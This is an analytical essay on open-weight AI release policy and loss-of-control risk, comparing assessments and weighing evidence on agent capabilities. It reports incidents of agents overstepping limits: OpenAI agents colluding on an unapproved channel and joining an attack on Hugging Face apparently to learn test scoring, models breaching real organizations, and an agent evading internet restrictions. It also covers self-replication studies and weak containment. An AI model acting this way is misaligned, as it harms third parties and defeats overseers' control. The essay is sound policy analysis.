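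Loss of control requires a model to have certain tendencies as well as certain abilities. Removing virology from the training data would make a model less useful to a terrorist, but would have no obvious effect on whether an agent stops when its owner tells it to. Developers also can't easily filter out the relevant abilities, because people want agents that can plan and program. Casper and colleagues raise a similar difficulty with hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same skills.

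An assessor who looks only at misuse could therefore find that filtering has made a model reasonably safe to publish, and miss that filtering does little about autonomous behavior. In this case a narrow scope could favor openness, but only if the model were capable enough as an agent to be dangerous.

The other main safeguard is training a model to resist tampering. Developers of these methods often claim that a model can withstand thousands of examples of harmful fine-tuning. According to Casper and colleagues, even the best defenses fail within several hundred steps, or small adjustments to the weights, when other researchers attack them. Withstanding thousands of steps might not help much either, because an attacker could run them in minutes for tens of dollars. A trained habit of obeying a stop order might be equally easy to remove, although the paper does not discuss this.

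Casper and colleagues consider openness valuable for research and for spreading power, and want better safeguards so that people can have those benefits at less risk. They don't conclude that developers should keep their weights closed. They discuss releasing models in stages, which lets a developer watch for unexpected uses before it publishes the weights. They also want developers to test models after tampering with them. As far as they knew, OpenAI was the only developer of a frontier open-weight model to have reported such tests before release, which it did for gpt-oss.

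### Left out as a risk, kept as a red line

Tse and colleagues omit loss of control from their list of risks for lack of evidence that openness worsens it. However, a footnote includes it with weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation among their "red lines", the outcomes their framework treats as unacceptable. Developers are supposed to suspend or postpone the release of any model that crosses one. The red lines come from an earlier framework for AI models in general, which may explain the mismatch.

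The framework also calls for stricter thresholds for open models than for closed ones. Tse and colleagues ask developers to consider where people will use the model, who or what could trigger harm, and what the model could do after fine-tuning. Developers should then judge whether these together exceed what society can absorb. Open release makes the first two less predictable, so a capability that is acceptable in a closed model may not be in an open one.

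Their claim about the evidence also seems to conflict with what their framework says about accident risks. There, they list the ability to game monitoring after deployment among the flaws that can spread from a few open models to many products. The two International AI Safety Reports discuss nearly the same flaw and refer the reader to loss of control. So Tse and colleagues do describe one way openness could make loss of control worse, but under a different heading.

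They promise to add loss of control to the list if future evidence shows that open release amplifies it. That rule is sensible as long as someone can find the evidence. But they also note that open release makes a model's spread and effects harder to track, so the lack of evidence may partly result from the openness they are assessing.

In practice, the framework is fairly cautious and recommends restricted or gradual release for models of intermediate risk. Its example is GLM-5.3, a model from Z.AI, the company that co-wrote the framework. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then Z.AI widened access through its own service, and it published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. The stated reason was that people could use the model for harm as well as good.

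*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* separates the subjects in a similar way. For open-weight models, it calls for tests of worst-case misuse, including deliberate retraining. Under loss of control, it calls for tests with clear red lines that measure whether models can undermine human control and whether they tend to do so. Researchers could combine the two by retraining an open-weight model and then testing how it behaves as an agent.

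### Comparing the assessments

The table includes the two 2024 assessments and *AI as Normal Technology*, the 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, for comparison. The table separates how each publication treats loss of control in general from how it treats loss of control when discussing open weights.

| Publication | Loss of control in general | Loss of control in connection with open weights | Position on openness |
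|---|---|---|---|
| Kapoor and colleagues (2024) | Takeover set aside in a footnote | Absent | Evidence too weak to characterize the marginal risk |
| NTIA (2024) | Mentioned, mainly in an endnote | Mentioned | No restrictions yet; monitor |
| *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) | Analyzed | Mentioned once | No policy advice; judge openness by marginal risk |
| Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) | Analyzed | Mentioned | Cautiously promote open releases |
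| Samwald and colleagues (July 2025) | Assessment required | Same duty as for closed models | No exemption for open models with systemic risk |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026) | Analyzed | Mentioned once | Evaluate before release, with extra tests |
| *Singapore Consensus* (2026) | Research priority | Absent | Manage misuse as a shared international interest |
| Casper and colleagues (2026) | Not among the 16 problems | Absent | Keep the benefits; improve safeguards and tests |
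| Tse and colleagues (2026) | Kept as a red line | Left out of the risks, with a reason | Release in stages; suspend if a model crosses a red line |

Publications that analyze loss of control are not clearly more cautious about open weights than those that don't. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss misalignment at some length and favor openness. Casper and colleagues barely discuss it and focus on the dangers of release. Tse and colleagues would suspend some releases, but they don't think openness makes loss of control worse.

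This is weak evidence against the idea that scope drives conclusions, because hardly any of the assessments in the table examine loss of control and open weights together in any depth. A chapter on loss of control can't influence the advice on open weights if that advice doesn't draw on it.

There are also only nine cases, and their contributors overlap heavily. Bommasani worked on at least four of them and on the California report. Bengio chaired both International AI Safety Reports, led one of the working groups for the European code and co-wrote the paper on technical problems. Stephen Casper, that paper's lead author, contributed to both International AI Safety Reports and commented on the framework by Tse and colleagues. People who work together this often are likely to share assumptions, including that open weights are a misuse problem.

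Publication dates also matter. The two International AI Safety Reports are the closest thing here to a controlled comparison, because they share a chair, many writers and a similar treatment of loss of control. The later report is noticeably more cautious about open release. A wider scope didn't cause that change, and whatever did could also explain other differences between publications from 2024 and 2026.

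The documents also serve different purposes. NTIA had to advise a president, the International AI Safety Reports avoid policy advice, and the European code explains how companies can meet legal duties, so a refusal to recommend restrictions means something different in each.

Finally, authors often choose their own scope. Someone who worries about loss of control is more likely to write about it and may already be wary of open weights. A company that publishes its models, as Z.AI does, has a commercial reason to prefer a framework that permits publication. A strong pattern in the table could therefore reflect what the authors already believed. A better test would be to have the same people assess one release twice, first for misuse alone and then with autonomy included, and check whether their advice changed.

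## The 2024 reasons for exclusion against later evidence

In July 2024, NTIA gave its reasons for not discussing loss of control in depth. It said that AI agents could not carry out complex or open-ended tasks independently. It also said that loss of control would probably require capabilities beyond those of any known system, and wider permissions and more resources than people were giving AI systems. By December 2026, agents could do many complex tasks and people were giving them wide permissions. NTIA's claims about open-ended tasks and missing capabilities have become weaker but are still partly true.

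### Complex tasks

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's "50% time horizon", the usual measure of what an AI agent can do alone. METR times specialists on software, machine-learning and hacking tasks, gives AI agents the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the human time. The horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. It measures how hard a task is rather than how long the agent takes, and an agent that succeeds is typically several times faster than a person, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

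When NTIA's report came out, the best model on this measure was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at about 11 minutes. OpenAI's GPT-4o was at five to nine minutes, depending on which tasks and testing software METR (2026) used. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours, some 65 times as long as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's horizon. In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

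The 12-hour figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 61 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR had few tasks that were too hard for the model. It had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks it expected to take them eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR staff urged people not to treat the latest results as definitive.

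*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But dividing the lower end of METR's interval by 2.3 still gives more than two hours, about 12 times the 2024 figure.

Fithian (2026) also points out, in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, that tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI systems as tasks that take 30 minutes. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with a fairly small improvement, while going from 30 minutes to five hours takes a much larger one. The models of mid-2024 were in that lower range, so "65 times" exaggerates how far agents have come. This effect doesn't explain the later rise from half an hour to several hours, though.

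Progress has also surprised people who follow it closely. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, guessed in January that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, as she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she considered her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative. NTIA's statement that agents could not independently perform complex tasks was fair in 2024, but later models have made it outdated.

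### Open-ended tasks

METR's tasks have clear instructions and results that a computer can check, but much real work has neither. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when an automatic check is used.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a new set of results that METR published in November 2026. The set added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of these, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Sayash Kapoor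 welcomed METR's more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how often agents completed tasks from the company's own research alone. Between March and October 2026, the share rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

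In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such data to argue that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do in real workplaces, and that the gap is growing. This is a serious objection to forecasts that extend METR's curve by a few years. It gives less support to NTIA's claim that agents could not do such work independently at all. An agent that on its own finishes a third of half-day research tasks is unreliable, but its owner could still leave it running for a long time.

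People also still direct most of the work at the leading companies. METR spent 11 weeks examining AI research at Anthropic and concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that human researchers remained in control and mainly used the models as assistants, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

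A runaway agent would need to do both tasks with clear results and open-ended ones. Renting a server or breaking into one has a clear result, and developers can train models on such tasks by rewarding success. Choosing a way to earn money or staying unnoticed for a month is closer to the open-ended work that agents still do badly. NTIA's claim about open-ended tasks is therefore weaker than it was in 2024, but it still partly holds.

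### Copying and keeping running

NTIA's endnote named self-replication as one way an AI system might evade control. Two studies have since tested parts of it.

In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University tested agents built on two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. They told each agent to copy itself and counted a trial as a success if a separate working copy was running at the end. The Llama agent succeeded in five of ten trials and the Qwen agent in nine of ten.

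The experiment shows less than the title suggests. The researchers asked the agents to do the copying, and the agents already had the model's files and a machine that could run them. Copying files and starting a program are routine tasks for a system administrator. The agents did not have to pay for anything, get past any security, or survive an attempt to remove them. The researchers also ran only ten trials per model.

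However, the setup is less artificial for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because anyone who runs a downloaded model already has its files, quite possibly on the machine where the agent is working.

*RepliBench* (2025), by Sid Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, split self-replication into four parts: getting money and other resources, taking model weights out of a developer's systems, installing a copy on new machines, and keeping it running there. The researchers wrote 20 groups of tasks and tested five leading models. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 groups, and in 9 when the researchers used only the hardest versions of the tasks.

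The models that Black and colleagues tested could rent cloud computers and take weights from weakly protected systems, but they struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last. The researchers concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication. They tested the four parts of self-replication separately, mostly in simulations, so their results don't show how often a model could do everything in sequence. One of those parts, taking the weights, hardly matters once a developer has published them.

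These results are also old. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour, compared with 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year later. A newer model would presumably pass more of the tasks, but this has not been tested.

Reliability has improved more slowly than the headline 50% horizon. According to Metavert, the length of task that models complete 80% of the time was about 66 minutes for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 70 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6 two months later, while the 50% horizon doubled. An agent with an 80% chance of completing each task would complete ten in a row about 11% of the time.

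If forty agents made independent attempts at that success rate, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 99%. But the attempts would probably not be independent. METR found that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a model always fails at one step in the chain, running more copies of it won't help.

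NTIA's point about missing capabilities is weaker now because models have shown many of the separate abilities, at least in tests. But none of the studies shows a system that kept itself running for long while people tried to stop it, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still judged in February that the relevant capabilities had not reached the necessary level.

### Permissions and resources

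NTIA's point about permissions described how people used AI systems in 2024, but their habits have since changed. At OpenAI, agents now launch and monitor training runs, giving them access to some of the most expensive computers in the world. In October 2026, the median researcher there used $2,400 worth of agent services a day at list prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. When asked what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, researchers gave a median answer of 30% of their team's computing power.

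An AI company is not a typical workplace, and most people give agents much less access. But NTIA's reason was about the access AI systems are given in general, and this kind of danger requires only some users who grant broad permissions.

The 2026 incidents revealed another weakness in this reason, because agents sometimes got access that nobody had given them. METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face and reported in August that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to find out how the test was scored.

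*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports a similar problem at Anthropic, where three models broke into real organizations during tests that staff had set up incorrectly. A malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems.

NTIA treated capabilities and permissions as separate requirements, and for most software they are. But an agent that is good at hacking can use that capability to get permissions, so for such an agent the two requirements are not independent.

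These cases are limited as evidence. The developers held all the models and were testing their hacking skills, and OpenAI had deliberately reduced refusals. If an agent is told to break into a practice target but breaks into a real one because the test is misconfigured, it may have mistaken one for the other. That is weaker evidence of a tendency to evade control than an agent knowingly crossing a boundary. Even so, these agents had enough access to do damage outside their tests, so NTIA's claim that AI systems lack such permissions is out of date.

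### How soon open models catch up

The longest time horizons and these break-ins all involved closed models. This evidence is relevant to open weights only if open models reach the same level, and most recent estimates put them three to seven months behind.

| Estimate | What it compares | How far open models are behind |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka (December 2026) | General ability | 93 days |
| Mozilla (September 2026) | METR's time horizons | 4.4 months |
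| Barry | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a general index. On December 3, the best open-weight model was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro. It was 64 days behind when its weights were released in November, and the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

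By the same method, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind the best closed agents when it came out in July 2024, the month of NTIA's report. Commenters had given NTIA estimates ranging from six months to a year and a half, so it isn't clear that the delay has shortened since then. What open models can do once they catch up has changed more, since the best closed agents in 2024 could do only a few minutes' work.

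Mozilla's estimate of a 4.4-month delay is the most relevant to autonomy because it uses METR's data. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that this agrees with the research group Epoch AI's estimate of four months. Mozilla put the time horizon of closed models at 8 to 12 hours, doubling every 5.5 months. A 4.4-month delay would put the best open models at roughly five to seven hours. NTIA's claim that agents can't do complex tasks is therefore out of date for open-weight models as well.

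Mozilla also calculated that the open models' horizon was doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. That seems unlikely, because developers of open models learn a good deal from closed ones. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy.

The delay is longer for hacking. Epoch AI estimates it at six to seven months, with Z.AI's GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute had put the delay on such tasks at four to seven months. Adding six or seven months to the date of the Hugging Face attack gives January or February 2027 as a rough date for open-weight models that could hack as well as the ones OpenAI was testing. The date would be later if OpenAI's models were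 ahead of anything on sale at the time.

Few people could run such a model on their own equipment. The files of Kimi K3, an earlier model from Moonshot, take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla suggests running it on 64 or more specialized chips. Mozilla describes the model as open but says most people who have it can't run it. On the general index that Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below.

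NTIA's point about resources therefore still partly holds, but only until smaller models reach the same level. NTIA itself noted that Meta's Llama 3 8B, which was too small to meet the executive order's definition, beat the much larger Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks.

The public estimates of the delay may understate how much warning officials could get from closed models, because the estimates count from when a closed model goes on sale. According to The Indian Express, the models behind Anthropic's faster progress were internal and unreleased. An official who could examine such models would learn of a dangerous ability earlier. However, METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. METR could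 still publish its main conclusions, but a government would want to see the redacted evidence before it set a threshold.

### Responses that would still work after release

The companies responded to the 2026 incidents in ways that depend, to different degrees, on holding the weights:

- **Pausing training.** OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks, according to *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026). A company that publishes its weights can also stop work on its next model, but this has no effect on the last one.
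- **Stopping use.** In September, after an agent got past its internet restrictions during training, OpenAI said it would stop running its most capable models with access to tools, as the Press Trust of India reported. Nobody can do this for downloaded copies. A cloud company can shut down the ones on its own servers, if it knows about them.
- **Restricting access.** A developer can limit an open-weight model to selected users only until it publishes the weights.
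- **Monitoring.** METR was able to reconstruct what 1,200 agents had said to one another because OpenAI had records. For a downloaded model, whoever runs it decides whether to keep any.
- **Containment.** Anyone can run an agent in a closed-off environment, and this works as well for open weights as for closed ones. It depends on the operator's care and skill, and specialists at OpenAI and Anthropic got it wrong.

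A delay between finishing a model and publishing its weights is valuable because the options are much better before release. The analyst firm RedMonk found that this delay has been getting longer, according to the Japanese trade press article *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* in @IT. But the reasons for the delay have been shifting from safety reviews to commercial decisions, and a company that waits for commercial reasons may not use the time for testing.

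Governments can still forbid people to use a model after its release. In late July 2026, less than a week after Moonshot published Kimi K3, the White House suggested that it might ban American companies from using Chinese models. It complained that Chinese developers had copied abilities from American models without permission, which is unrelated to loss of control. Within days, 235 companies, including Google and OpenAI, had signed a letter opposing restrictions on open models. A ban would work best on large companies with lawyers, which are probably not the most careless operators.

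Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for all the leading laboratories to slow down voluntarily. The Indian Express lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI among the supporters, and Nvidia's chief executive and President Trump among the opponents. Moonshot and Amazon, whose open-weight models lead Raschka's Chinese and American rankings, are on neither list. If only the closed developers slowed down, open models would catch up sooner, and officials would have less time to learn from closed models before open ones matched them.

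An accident with an open-weight model would also be harder to learn about. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. OpenAI could find this out because it ran the agents and could check what they had done. If a downloaded agent broke into a company's systems, the victim might see only an ordinary hacking attempt, and the agent's owner might never find out or might keep quiet. A lack of reported cases would therefore be weak evidence that such accidents don't happen.
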